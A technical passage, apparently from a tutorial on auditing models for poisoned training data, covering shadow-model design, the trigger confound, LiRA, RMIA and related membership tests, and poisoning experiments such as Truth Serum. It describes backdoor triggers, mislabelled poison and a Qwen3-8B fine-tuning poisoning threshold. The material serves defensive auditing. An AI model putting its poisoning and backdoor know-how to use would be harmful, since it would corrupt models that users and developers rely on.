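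The opposite problem arises when the dataset contains so much poison that half of it produces the full effect. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) and found that in models trained on random halves of the data, the number of poisoned images no longer affected the output. Their method for finding poisoned images relies on that effect, so it separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. When they cut the subsets to 30% of the data, the AUC rose to 0.99. That fix suits searching a dataset but not auditing a target, because shadow models trained on about 750 poisoned images would show a larger effect per image than a target trained on 2,500.

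### The trigger confound

An auditor adapting Shokri and colleagues' method might put all the poisoned images into every shadow model's training set, use the models' outputs on those images as the "in" examples, and take the "out" examples from clean data. The trigger would then appear in all of the "in" examples and none of the "out" examples.

The attack classifier can now score perfectly by recognising the trigger, without learning anything about membership. The prediction vector is enough to reveal the trigger if, for example, a backdoored model gives "dog" a probability above 0.98 on triggered images and a lower one on most dog photos. Testing the classifier on more shadow models would not expose the mistake if the auditor built their examples in the same way. Applied to a backdoored target, the classifier would flag every triggered image as a member, including new images that the target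 was never trained on.

The same problem occurs in ordinary membership inference whenever members and non-members come from different sources. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) notes that membership scores then reflect the difference between the sources as well as membership. With poisoned data, the trigger and the false label create a similar difference between members and non-members, even if all the photos came from one source.

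The remedy is to include poisoned samples among the "out" examples. These have the same trigger and label as the poisoned "in" examples, but the shadow model never trained on them. In the running example, each shadow model could train on a random 250 of the 500 images and use the other 250 as "out" examples. Both groups then carry the red square, so the attack classifier can only succeed by finding the small difference that training made. Its accuracy will probably drop sharply. If it drops to 50%, the earlier perfect score came entirely from the trigger.

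Design C provides these controls automatically, since every poisoned image is "out" for about half the models. In design A, z is the control in the "out" models. Design B has no held-out poisoned images unless the auditor adds some, and even then its "out" models have no backdoor, so they cannot show how a backdoored model responds to a triggered image it was not trained on.

Held-out samples must match the trained ones in every respect except membership. If the poisoner used only horse photos, the held-out samples should be horse photos too. A square in a slightly different shade, or different image compression, could let the attack classifier tell the two groups apart without detecting membership. Splitting the real poison set at random is therefore safer than making new samples. An auditor who has to make some should put them on both sides of the split, so that who made a sample does not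 predict whether the model trained on it.

Two checks can reveal a remaining confound:

- **Classify the images without a model.** *FiMMIA* (2025) trains a simple classifier on basic features of the inputs, such as texture, to tell members from non-members. If the two groups really match, its AUC should be about 0.5. It found severe mismatches in most of the published text and image benchmarks it examined.
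- **Run the test on a model that never saw the samples.** *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a blind baseline. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the groups, so only the additional accuracy on the real target counts as evidence of membership.

For a backdoor, the blind model should be trained on other images with the same trigger. A blind model trained only on clean data would classify the triggered horse as a horse, and the test would return "out" for a reason unrelated to z.

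### Which label to test

The auditor should score z with the poisoner's label. If the target trained on the horse as a "dog", training pushed the probability of "dog" up and the probability of "horse" down. A test that scores the original label and treats high confidence as a sign of membership would therefore make z look less like a member. The target's prediction vector contains both probabilities, so scoring the poisoner's label needs no extra query.

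Querying the untouched photo with the label "horse" tests for the original instead of z, and the original may well be in the clean data. If the auditor thinks the original was in the target's training data, both groups of shadow models should be trained on it. In a clean-label attack there is only one label to test, and only the trigger or other alteration distinguishes z from the original.

### When the poison rate is unknown

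An auditor rarely knows how many poisoned samples the target trained on, and guessing the percentage is not enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The resulting model classified 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7".

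Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, which made the poison a much smaller share of the data. The attack success rate on those other digits rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. They suggest that clean images of the same digits let the model learn that the patch, not the digit, goes with the label "7".

Fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3-8B, produced a similar result. The same poisoned share could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one. With 100,000 clean examples, the model learned the planted behaviour only when the training set also included at least about 500 poisoned examples.

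The shadow models therefore need a plausible number of poisoned samples, a plausible share of them in the training data, and the right sort of clean data. In the running example, the clean data should include plenty of correctly labelled horses without a red square.

The auditor can train a few shadow models at each of several poison levels, such as 50, 500 and 2,500 images, and measure how often the trigger works on new photos. They then keep the levels at which the shadow models respond to the trigger about as often as the target does. Measuring this on several classes helps. In the digit experiment, the patch nearly always worked on new images of 0 to 4, with or without the extra clean data, so testing only those digits would have missed the difference. If the result for z is the same at every remaining level, not knowing the poison rate does little harm. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

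### Near-duplicates

If the poison set contains two almost identical versions of the mislabelled horse, such as two crops of one photo, an "out" model that lacks z but has the other version will behave much as if it had trained on z. Design A then shows almost no effect and may miss a real member. Tramèr and colleagues similarly point out that exact copies make the model confident about the sample whether or not the original was in training.

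In design C, separate coin tosses for the two versions distort the memorisation estimate. Suppose a model gives "dog" with probability 0.95 if it trained on z, 0.90 if it trained only on the other version, and 0.02 if it trained on neither. Half of the "out" models trained on the other version, so their average is (0.90 + 0.02)/2 = 0.46. The estimate is therefore 0.95 − 0.46 = 0.49, compared with 0.93 without the duplicate.

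Near-duplicates are common in standard datasets. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that strongly affected a model's answer on a particular test image. When the effect was above 0.4, the training and test images were nearly always near-duplicates or from the same series of photos. CIFAR-100 had many such pairs.

The auditor should group near-duplicates before splitting the data and toss one coin for each group. The test can then detect whether the target trained on at least one member of the group, but not which one. Grouping also protects the controls, because a model can learn about a held-out image from a near-copy in its training set.

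### How many models are enough?

In design C with 128 models, z will be in about 64 and out of about 64. Each model either gives the poisoner's label on z or does not. If the true rate in a group is p, the variance of one model's answer is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The standard error of the memorisation estimate, its typical sampling error, is therefore

√( p_in(1 − p_in)/64 + p_out(1 − p_out)/64 ) ≤ √( 0.25/64 + 0.25/64 ) ≈ 0.088

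or at most about 0.09. Coin tosses will not split the models exactly in half, but a split of 53 to 75 raises the limit only to 0.090. Feldman and Zhang prove a more cautious bound, which also covers the risk of very uneven splits. For 128 models it gives a typical error of about 0.20.

For a single mislabelled picture, 128 models are more than enough. With rates of 0.95 and 0.02, the memorisation score is 0.93, about 29 times its standard error of 0.03. But 128 models are far too few for one of 500 triggered images. If the "out" models already answer "dog" 99% of the time, training on z can raise that rate by at most 0.01, which is less than the standard error of 0.012. Making the difference three times its standard error would take about 900 models in each group. A test that uses the models' probabilities, and not only their answers, can get more information from the same models.

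The number of "out" models also limits how confidently the auditor can rule out false alarms on z. Jagielski and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a rate estimated from a count. In their example, an outcome that never occurs in 500 training runs could still have a true rate of up to 1.1%. The table applies the same calculation to other pool sizes, assuming an even split.

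| Total models | Models per group | Largest standard error | Highest false-alarm rate consistent with none seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.18 | 28% |
| 128 | 64 | 0.09 | 7.9% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.05 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.03 | 1.1% |

Modi and colleagues used 400 models for each audit, 200 with the planted sample and 200 without. As a check, they repeated one audit with 1,000 models, and the estimated lower bound on ε rose only from 3.71 to 4.01.

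They also started every model from the same initial weights, so that only the data would make the models differ. This helps in measuring a sample's effect on a known training process, but it is risky in judging a target whose starting weights are unknown. The shadow models would vary less than the target could, so an unusual output caused by the target's starting weights might look like evidence of membership.

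Training only part of each reference model saves compute but can hide memorisation. Feldman and Zhang trained one full network on CIFAR-100, kept all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on thousands of random subsets, which was 720 times faster. With this method, only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the models were fully retrained. The kept layers had already trained on every image, so the "out" models had still been exposed to the images they were meant to exclude.

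## How does a likelihood-ratio test make better use of the same models?

An auditor who has trained "in" and "out" models for a suspect sample still has to decide which group the target model resembles. The attack classifier of Shokri and colleagues applies one rule to all samples of a class, however easy or hard they are to classify. To show how much samples differ, Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared their losses on individual images. Some images had a low loss even in models that had never trained on them, while others had a very low loss in models that had trained on them and a high loss in the rest.

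Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) therefore models each sample separately. They compared it with the attack classifier using the same 256 shadow models:

| Test | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The two tests have similar average accuracy, but LiRA finds 28 times as many CIFAR-10 members at the low false-positive rate. Setting a separate threshold for each class did not close this gap.

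### How LiRA works

LiRA compares the hypothesis that the target trained on the sample with the hypothesis that it did not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging a sample when this ratio passes a threshold gives the highest true-positive rate of any test with the same false-positive rate.

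Ideally, the evidence would be the whole target model, but nobody can calculate how likely training was to produce a particular set of weights. LiRA uses only the model's confidence in the sample's label:

1. Train shadow models with and without the sample, or take them from a pool like design C in the previous section.
2. Query each one on the sample and record p, the probability it gives to the label. For a poisoned sample, this is the poisoner's label.
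3. Convert each p to log-odds, φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ for the "in" models, and again for the "out" models.
5. Query the target, convert its probability in the same way, and compare the heights of the two normal curves at that value.

The likelihood ratio is

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where φ is now the target's value and N is the normal density,

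N(φ; μ, σ²) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(φ − μ)² / (2σ²)).

Taking logarithms gives a form that is easier to read:

log Λ = (φ − μ_out)²/(2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)²/(2σ_in²) + log(σ_out/σ_in)

The first term grows as the target moves away from the "out" average, and the second grows as it moves away from the "in" average. The last term corrects for the different widths of the two curves.

The test converts probabilities to log-odds because probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. Log-odds can take any value, and Carlini and colleagues found them to be approximately normal. When p is very close to 1, a computer may lose precision when calculating 1 − p. Summing the probabilities of the other classes avoids this but requires the full prediction vector.

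*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) points out that LiRA has the Neyman–Pearson guarantee only if its normal curves are right. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) checked this assumption sample by sample. For one CIFAR-10 network, about 6% of samples failed a normality test that 5% would fail by chance. For a CIFAR-100 network, 74% of the "in" distributions failed. LiRA and related tests still did better than the alternatives with enough shadow models, so the approximation is useful even where it is inexact.

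### A worked example

Take the single horse picture mislabelled "dog", with no trigger. Suppose the shadow models and the target give these log-odds for "dog":

| | Log-odds | Standard deviation | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Out" models | −3.0 on average | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| "In" models | 1.5 on average | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Target | 0.9 | | 0.71 |

The target is 3.25 standard deviations above the "out" average and only 0.6 below the "in" average. The calculation is:

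- "In" density: (0.399/1.0) × e^(−0.18) ≈ 0.333
- "Out" density: (0.399/1.2) × e^(−5.28) ≈ 0.00169
- Likelihood ratio: 0.333/0.00169 ≈ 197

The target's output is about 197 times as likely if the target trained on the picture as if it did not. Converting this ratio into a probability of membership also requires the prior, which a later section covers.

The earlier attack classifier's cut-off of 0.9 misses this picture but would flag an easy dog photo to which the target gives a confidence of 0.98, or log-odds of 3.9. If "out" models average 3.6 on that photo and "in" models average 4.2, both with a standard deviation of 1.0, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the high confidence is not evidence for or against membership.

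LiRA can only detect a sample if training on it changed the model's output. In the earlier example, for one of the 500 images with the red square, "out" models gave "dog" a probability of 0.990 and "in" models gave it 0.996. The gap is easier to see in log-odds, where the values are 4.6 and 5.5, but if each group has a standard deviation of 1.0, the two groups still overlap heavily. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would detect about 1.5% of the models that trained on this image, compared with 79% for the mislabelled horse.

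### What each step adds

Carlini and colleagues started from the simple loss threshold and added LiRA's components one at a time. The table gives the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The "out"-only column is for a version, described below, that needs less compute.

| Test | "In" and "out" models | "Out" models only |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all samples | 0.0% | 0.0% |
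| Plus a threshold for each sample | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Plus log-odds | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Plus normal curves | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Plus queries on altered copies | 8.4% | 7.1% |

Without a threshold for each sample, log-odds and extra queries raised the rate only to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Once each sample had its own threshold, the normal curves gave the largest proportional gain when both "in" and "out" models were used. The curves account for how much each sample's results vary, whereas a threshold halfway between the two averages does not.

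The test in the last row also queries the model on mirrored or slightly shifted copies of each image, because developers often train on such copies. A model that memorised the image may be unusually confident on them too. A single query found 5.6% of members, adding the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and 18 copies raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible copies gave no further improvement.

Copies of a poisoned image must keep the trigger intact, since a shift could push a small square in the corner out of the frame. The combined ratio also exaggerates the strength of the evidence because LiRA, as Rossi and colleagues note, treats the scores on different copies as independent. Two copies with a ratio of 197 each would give a combined ratio of about 39,000, even if the second query added almost no new information. The combined score can still rank samples well.

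### The offline version

The full test is "online", meaning that the tester trains "in" models after learning which sample to test. A new batch of suspects therefore requires new models. The offline version uses only "out" models, which the tester can train in advance. It measures how often a model that had not trained on the sample would be at least as confident as the target:

p_out = Pr[Z ≥ φ], where Z is normal with mean μ_out and variance σ_out²

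For the mislabelled horse, p_out is about 0.0006, the chance that a normal variable lands at least 3.25 standard deviations above its mean.

This figure relies on the far tail of a fitted curve, and 64 "out" models are too few to check a probability of six in ten thousand. If the true distribution were heavier-tailed, such as a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the same distance would give a probability of about 0.009, 15 times as high. The "out" density in the online ratio has the same weakness. Brännvall argues that the normal approximation is adequate because the target's output usually lies in the bulk of the distribution, but a memorised poisoned sample lies far out in the "out" tail.

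The offline version also cannot check whether the target's output is typical of shadow models trained on the sample. If the target is generally more confident than the shadow models, perhaps because the developer trained it for longer, the test may mistake a non-member for a member.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the offline version loses. Carlini and colleagues reported a true-positive rate at most 20% lower than the online version's with the same number of models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, the offline version had an AUC of 0.55 with 127 "out" models, while the online version, which added 127 "in" models, reached 0.72. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also found a large gap, with true-positive rates of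 3.3% offline and 10.3% online at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The offline version is less useful for auditing poisoned data, because the training data for the "out" models must include the rest of any poison set, and the auditor cannot train them before finding it. Design C also supplies "in" models without extra training, so the online test is the natural choice.

### The trouble with few models

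LiRA needs a good estimate of the spread in each group, and small samples give poor ones. In the worked example, the true "out" standard deviation is 1.2. With four "out" models, the auditor might easily estimate 0.8, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 197 to about 97,000, or 1.8, which would lower it to about 16.

With fewer than 64 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues got better results by calculating one fixed "in" variance and one fixed "out" variance across all samples, while keeping separate means for each sample. With more models, separate variances worked slightly better. With 1,024 models, the true-positive rate was 8.4% with separate variances and 7.9% with fixed ones. Fixed variances can also help when the target generalises well. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* used 256 shadow models against a CIFAR-10 target with strong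 protection against overfitting, and identified 3.5% of members with fixed variances, compared with 2.7% with separate ones.

Fixed variances come mostly from ordinary samples, so they may be wrong for a poisoned one. If the fixed standard deviation were 2.0 for both groups, the ratio for the mislabelled horse would fall from 197 to about 6.

### RMIA: comparison with other samples

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) for testers who can train only a few models. It compares the suspect sample with many "population samples" (ordinary samples from a similar source that the target model did not train on) instead of estimating a spread for each sample.

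Let θ be the target, x the suspect and z a population sample. RMIA starts from a likelihood ratio between two possible worlds, one where the target trained on x and one where it trained on z instead. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into quantities that a tester can measure:

LR(x, z) = Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

Here Pr(x | θ) is the probability that the target gives to the label of x, and Pr(x) is the average probability that shadow models give to it. The test then has three steps:

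1. Divide the target's probability for the suspect by the shadow models' average.
2. Do the same for each population sample.
3. Count the share of population samples for which the suspect's result is at least γ times as large. If this share reaches a threshold β, flag the suspect as a member.

The population samples show how far the target model normally differs from the shadow models on data it has not seen. If the target is slightly more confident on everything, the results for the tested sample and the population samples both rise, so comparing them largely cancels the difference.

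The average Pr(x) should give equal weight to "in" and "out" models. The offline version has only "out" models, so it estimates the average as

Pr(x) ≈ ½ [(1 + a) · Pr_out(x) + (1 − a)]

where the tester chooses a by practising on the shadow models. For CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues used a = 0.3. Suppose "out" models give the mislabelled horse an average probability of 0.08 for "dog". The estimate is then ½(1.3 × 0.08 + 0.7) ≈ 0.40, and the target's 0.71 is about 1.8 times as large. On an ordinary photo where the target and the shadow models both give 0.95, the online result is 1. If the horse beats 990 of 1,000 population samples with γ = 1, its score is 0.99.

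With γ = 1, the expected false-positive rate is 1 − β, so a threshold of β = 0.99 should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members. This makes RMIA easier to calibrate than LiRA, but this rate applies to non-members that resemble the population samples. For a backdoor, the population samples should include held-out images with the same trigger and label, to avoid the trigger confound from the previous section.

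Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the two tests on CIFAR-10. Here the true-positive rate is at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| Shadow models | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: true positives | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both offline) | 0.53 | 0.48% | 0.69 | 1.19% |
| 4 (LiRA online, RMIA offline) | 0.67 | 1.38% | 0.71 | 2.91% |
| 254 (both online) | 0.72 | 3.39% | 0.72 | 4.31% |

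With one shadow model, RMIA nearly matched the AUC achieved with much larger pools, although more models improved its true-positive rate. It also handled unusual non-members better. When the non-members came from a different image collection, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, while RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of the other shadow-model tests. This is encouraging for testing poisoned samples, which are also unusual, but the experiment included no triggers or false labels.

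### One family of tests

LiRA and RMIA look very different, but Brännvall shows that both are likelihood-ratio tests from the same statistical family. They differ in how many quantities the tester estimates separately for each sample. Brännvall arranges four tests in order of complexity:

| Test | Estimated for each sample | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| BASE1 | One average over all shadow models | RMIA with γ = 1 |
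| BASE2 | "In" and "out" means | The score used with imitative models, below |
| BASE3 | Both means and one shared variance | |
| BASE4 | Both means and both variances | LiRA with at least 64 models |

BASE1 divides the target's probability by the shadow models' average and takes the logarithm. RMIA calculates the same ratio for the suspect, so the two tests rank samples in the same order when γ = 1.

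A test that estimates more quantities can use more information, but each estimate adds error when there are few shadow models. Brännvall compared the tests on 12 combinations of dataset and network, with between 4 and 254 shadow models. With 8 models, the simpler tests generally found more members at low false-positive rates. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 models, when estimates of the spread became reliable, and was still reversed at 254. The order was less consistent for AUC.

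Brännvall's own test, BaVarIA, replaces LiRA's sudden switch between fixed and separate variances with a gradual one. It starts from the variance across all samples and gives more weight to the suspect's own results as the number of models grows. If n models in a group have mean m and variance s² on the sample, the estimated variance is

σ² = [2σ_all² + n·s² + (n/(n + 1))·(m − μ_all)²] / (n + 2)

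where μ_all and σ_all² are the mean and variance for that group across all samples. One version, BaVarIA-n, puts this variance into LiRA's formula. Another, BaVarIA-t, also replaces the normal curves with Student-t distributions, whose heavier tails allow for uncertainty in the estimates. BaVarIA-t had a slightly higher AUC, but with few models it did worse at low false-positive rates.

With 64 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 1%, BaVarIA-n found 27.2% of members and LiRA found 26.6%, averaged over the 12 combinations. The difference was larger in the offline setting, where BaVarIA-n found 24.6% and LiRA found 21.6%.

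These gains may not carry over to poisoned samples. The last term in the numerator increases the estimated variance when a sample's mean is far from the average, as it is for a mislabelled image. Suppose "out" models have average log-odds of 3.0 across all samples, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The mislabelled horse has an "out" mean of −3.0 and a measured standard deviation of 1.2. With four "out" models, the formula raises that standard deviation to about 3.0, and the likelihood ratio falls from 197 to about 6 if the "in" estimate stays at 1.0. With 64 "out" models, the standard deviation rises only to about 1.5, and the ratio falls to about 39. BaVarIA-n would understate the evidence for this sample, but that is a safer mistake than LiRA's possible ratio of 97,000.

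### Imitative models

The methods above change how the tester analyses the shadow models, while *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* changes how the tester trains them. Ordinary shadow models differ from one another and from the target, so the tester needs many of them to average out the differences. Imitative models vary less because they learn to copy the target.

To test a known suspect, the tester first trains a model to reproduce the target's prediction vectors on data that exclude the suspect. The training puts extra weight on each sample's own class and the most likely wrong class. After 100 passes through the data, the tester saves this as an "out" model, then continues for another 20 passes on the correct labels of data that include the suspect. (For a poisoned suspect, "correct" would mean the poisoner's label.) The result is a matching "in" model. With the average log-odds of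 each group, the score is

(φ − μ_out)² − (φ − μ_in)²

With the numbers from the worked example, the score would be 3.9² − 0.6² = 14.85. A positive score means that the target is closer to the "in" models.

Ten imitative models require 10 × 120 = 1,200 passes, which is 4.7% of the 256 × 100 = 25,600 that LiRA requires. On CIFAR-10, the whole test took about 7 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 142 for LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 3.6% of members, compared with 2.6% for LiRA. On CIFAR-100, it found 19.8%, compared with 18.0% for LiRA. When the researchers kept the score but replaced the imitative models with ordinary shadow models, the CIFAR-10 result fell to 1.8%, so most of the benefit came from the imitation.

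The method suits an auditor who can query the target on a whole training set but cannot train hundreds of models. It may also help when the poison set is unknown, because an imitative model could copy the target's backdoor even if the auditor lacks the original poisoned images. The imitation data would probably need new images with the trigger, so that the "out" models learn the backdoor too.

The offline version is unsuitable for mislabelled samples. It has no "in" models for the suspect, so it uses the samples with the same label that the target classifies most confidently as stand-ins. For the mislabelled horse, these would be the easiest dog photos. If their average log-odds were 8, the score would be 3.9² − 7.1² ≈ −35, and the test would wrongly classify the picture as one the target had not trained on.

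### Choosing a test for the budget

| Shadow models the auditor can train | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | RMIA |
| About 10, with many queries to the target | Imitative models with the simple score |
| 8 to 32 | RMIA, or separate means with fixed variances |
| 64 to 128 | LiRA or BaVarIA-n |
| 256 or more | LiRA, or LiRA's normal curves fitted to imitative models |

The training time per model matters as much as the number of models. Carlini and colleagues took six minutes to train each CIFAR-10 model, or about 26 hours of computing for 256 models. They found that most of LiRA's improvement came with the first 64.

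An auditor testing a single poisoned sample should treat the table's results with caution. The experiments measured success across thousands of mostly ordinary samples, and tests that need few models rely partly on information from those samples, which may be misleading if the suspect behaves very differently. When the budget allows, it is better to train at least 64 models and plot the "in" and "out" results for the suspect itself, to see whether the groups separate and whether a normal curve is plausible.

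### How much of the original result still stands?

Later work supports LiRA's central idea of judging each sample against models trained with and without it. It is less clear whether LiRA is still the best test when many models are available. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA slightly ahead at very low false-positive rates even with 254 models. Brännvall found the reverse on most datasets, and in the experiments with imitative models, LiRA found four times as many CIFAR-10 members as RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The evidence favours LiRA when there are hundreds of models and RMIA when there are only a few.

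The original detection rates depend heavily on how the developer trained the target. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reproduced the CIFAR-10 experiment and then added stronger protection against overfitting. It also tried transfer learning, where the developer starts from a model already trained on a larger dataset:

| Target | Accuracy on new images | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
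|---|---|---|---|
| Original training method | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Stronger protection against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The original target's accuracy was only about 6 points higher on training images than on new ones, but its loss was 71 times as high on new images. LiRA used this large difference in confidence. These figures also depend on the tester being able to set the threshold using the target's own scores. A later section covers what happens when the tester can't.

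Some mismatches between the target and the shadow models harm LiRA less than others. Carlini and colleagues found that it worked just as well when the shadow models' data came from the same source as the target's but did not overlap with it. Using a different version of the same network design lowered the true-positive rate from 5% to 4% in one case. Guessing wrongly how the developer altered the training images did more harm, so an auditor who can ask the developer only one question about training should ask about those alterations.

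## Are poisoned samples easier to detect than clean ones?

Some poisoned samples are much easier to detect than clean ones, while others are about as hard to detect as an ordinary photo. The difference depends on whether the rest of the training data already teach the model to give the sample's label.

A model has to memorise a mislabelled or very unusual picture to fit it, whereas images that share a trigger and a label support one another, so each has little effect of its own. The table compares three invented samples from earlier sections, using log-odds for the label under test:

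| Sample | "Out" average | "In" average | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One horse mislabelled "dog", no trigger | −3.0 | 1.5 | 79% |
| One of 500 images with the red square | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.5% |
| An easy, correctly labelled dog photo | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.6% |

If both groups follow normal curves and the tester sets a threshold on the log-odds, the last column is

true-positive rate = Φ((μ_in − μ_out − 3.09·σ_out) / σ_in)

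where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and 3.09 standard deviations leave 0.1% in the upper tail. An auditor can calculate this from the shadow models before querying the target, to find out whether the test could detect the sample at all.

### Self-influence and the samples LiRA misses

Xu and Tan examined which members LiRA fails to find. They define a sample's self-influence as the target's log-odds for its label minus the average log-odds of K shadow models that did not train on it:

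self-influence = φ_target − (1/K)·Σ φ_k

This version differs from counterfactual memorisation in using one target instead of an average over many "in" models. For the mislabelled horse in the LiRA example, it is 0.9 − (−3.0) = 3.9. Offline LiRA depends on the same number. Its score, 1 − p_out, can be written as

score = Φ(self-influence / σ_out)

With a fixed σ_out, samples rank in the same order by score as by self-influence, so a member with low self-influence must get a low score. On CIFAR-10, Xu and Tan found that 31.1% of members scored below 0.6; a typical non-member should score about 0.5.

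A small neural network replaced the likelihood test. Its inputs are the target's loss on the sample and the mean and standard deviation of the shadow models' losses, and it is trained using another model whose training data are known. With this network, 98.5% of members scored above 0.6, but some non-members' scores rose too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the full method found 9.1% of members and online LiRA found 7.9%, a difference about as large as the reported spread of the results. The network on its own, with ordinary shadow models, found 8.0%.

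All of this work used clean data. The network would probably not make a test of one triggered image work, because it is trained on ordinary samples and cannot recover an effect that is barely present in the target's output.

### Poison that exposes other samples

Two experiments from 2022 are often cited as evidence that poisoning makes membership inference easier. Both mainly measured how much the poison exposed the clean samples it targeted.

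In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 Wide-ResNet models, a common type of image classifier, on random halves of CIFAR-10 and did the same for CIFAR-100. They picked 250 training images at random as targets. For each one, they added 1 to 16 copies, all with the same wrong label, to every model's training data. The correctly labelled original was in the training data of about half the models. They then ran LiRA on the originals, treating each model in turn as the one under attack and the others as shadow models.

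Adding eight mislabelled copies per image raised the membership test's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A single copy multiplied the true-positive rate by 1.75. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 22% to 69%. Finding half of the CIFAR-10 members meant wrongly flagging 24% of non-members without poisoning, but only 0.05% with it.

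One of the images, a ship, shows how this works. Without poison, models trained on the image gave "ship" a probability between 99.99% and 100%, and models not trained on it gave between 99.98% and 100%. With 16 mislabelled copies in every training set, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% with the original and 0% to 2.4% without it. The copies taught the models a wrong answer, which left much more room for the original to raise the probability of "ship".

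The experiment did not test for the mislabelled copies, which were in the training data of both the "in" and "out" models. It does support the idea that a sample is easy to detect when its label conflicts with what the model learns from the other data. A single mislabelled horse should be easy to detect because its label conflicts with those of thousands of clean horse photos. Each of the eight copies should be harder to detect because the model can learn the same label from the other seven. I expect a leave-one-out test to find the original easily and miss most of the individual copies.

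The results without poison are more direct evidence about mislabelled samples, because CIFAR-10 already contains some labelling errors. Tramèr and colleagues note that the images LiRA already detects well tend to be outliers, and their examples include a bird labelled "cat". Before any poisoning, the true-positive rate was 73% on the 5% of images that were easiest to detect and 0.1%, no better than guessing, on the hardest 5%. Adding four mislabelled copies of an image raised the rate on the hardest 5% to 43%.

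Poisoning helped LiRA only when the false labels agreed. When four copies of an image carried four different wrong labels, LiRA did worse at low false-positive rates than it did without poisoning. The models spread their probability almost evenly across the classes, and training on the original image barely changed that.

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) targeted a whole class instead of single images. Its CIFAR-10 experiments added 1,000 poisoned samples to 10,000 clean ones. The "dirty-label" version gave random wrong labels to pictures of the chosen class, such as aeroplanes. The "clean-label" version used correctly labelled pictures of other classes, such as horses, and changed their pixels slightly so that a pretrained network's internal features for them resembled those of aeroplanes.

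They scored clean images of the chosen class with a simple test based on the prediction vector. For one network, ResNet50, the results averaged over the ten classes were:

| Training data | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.597 | 1.1% | 84.8% |
| Dirty-label poison | 0.930 | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| Clean-label poison | 0.861 | 1.7% | 83.8% |

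The test is less useful to an auditor than its high AUCs suggest. With clean-label poison, it found under 2% of members at the lower false-positive rate. With dirty-label poison, a LiRA-type test using 128 shadow models had an AUC of only 0.694 and found less than 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is worse than guessing.

The clean-label effect also depended on the developer leaving the pretrained part of the network unchanged. When Chen and colleagues retrained that part as well, the clean-label AUC was 0.592, compared with 0.584 without poison. Dirty-label poison still gave an AUC of 0.942.

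### Differentially private training as a brake

Training can also stop a model from memorising a sample whose label conflicts with the rest of the data. The usual method, DP-SGD, provides the differential privacy guarantee from the section on reference models. It changes each training step as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for each sample in the batch, which is the direction and size of the weight change that the sample calls for.
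2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C.
3. Add up the shortened gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights.

With gradients g_i and noise multiplier s, the update uses

g = (1/B) · [Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + N(0, s²C²I)]

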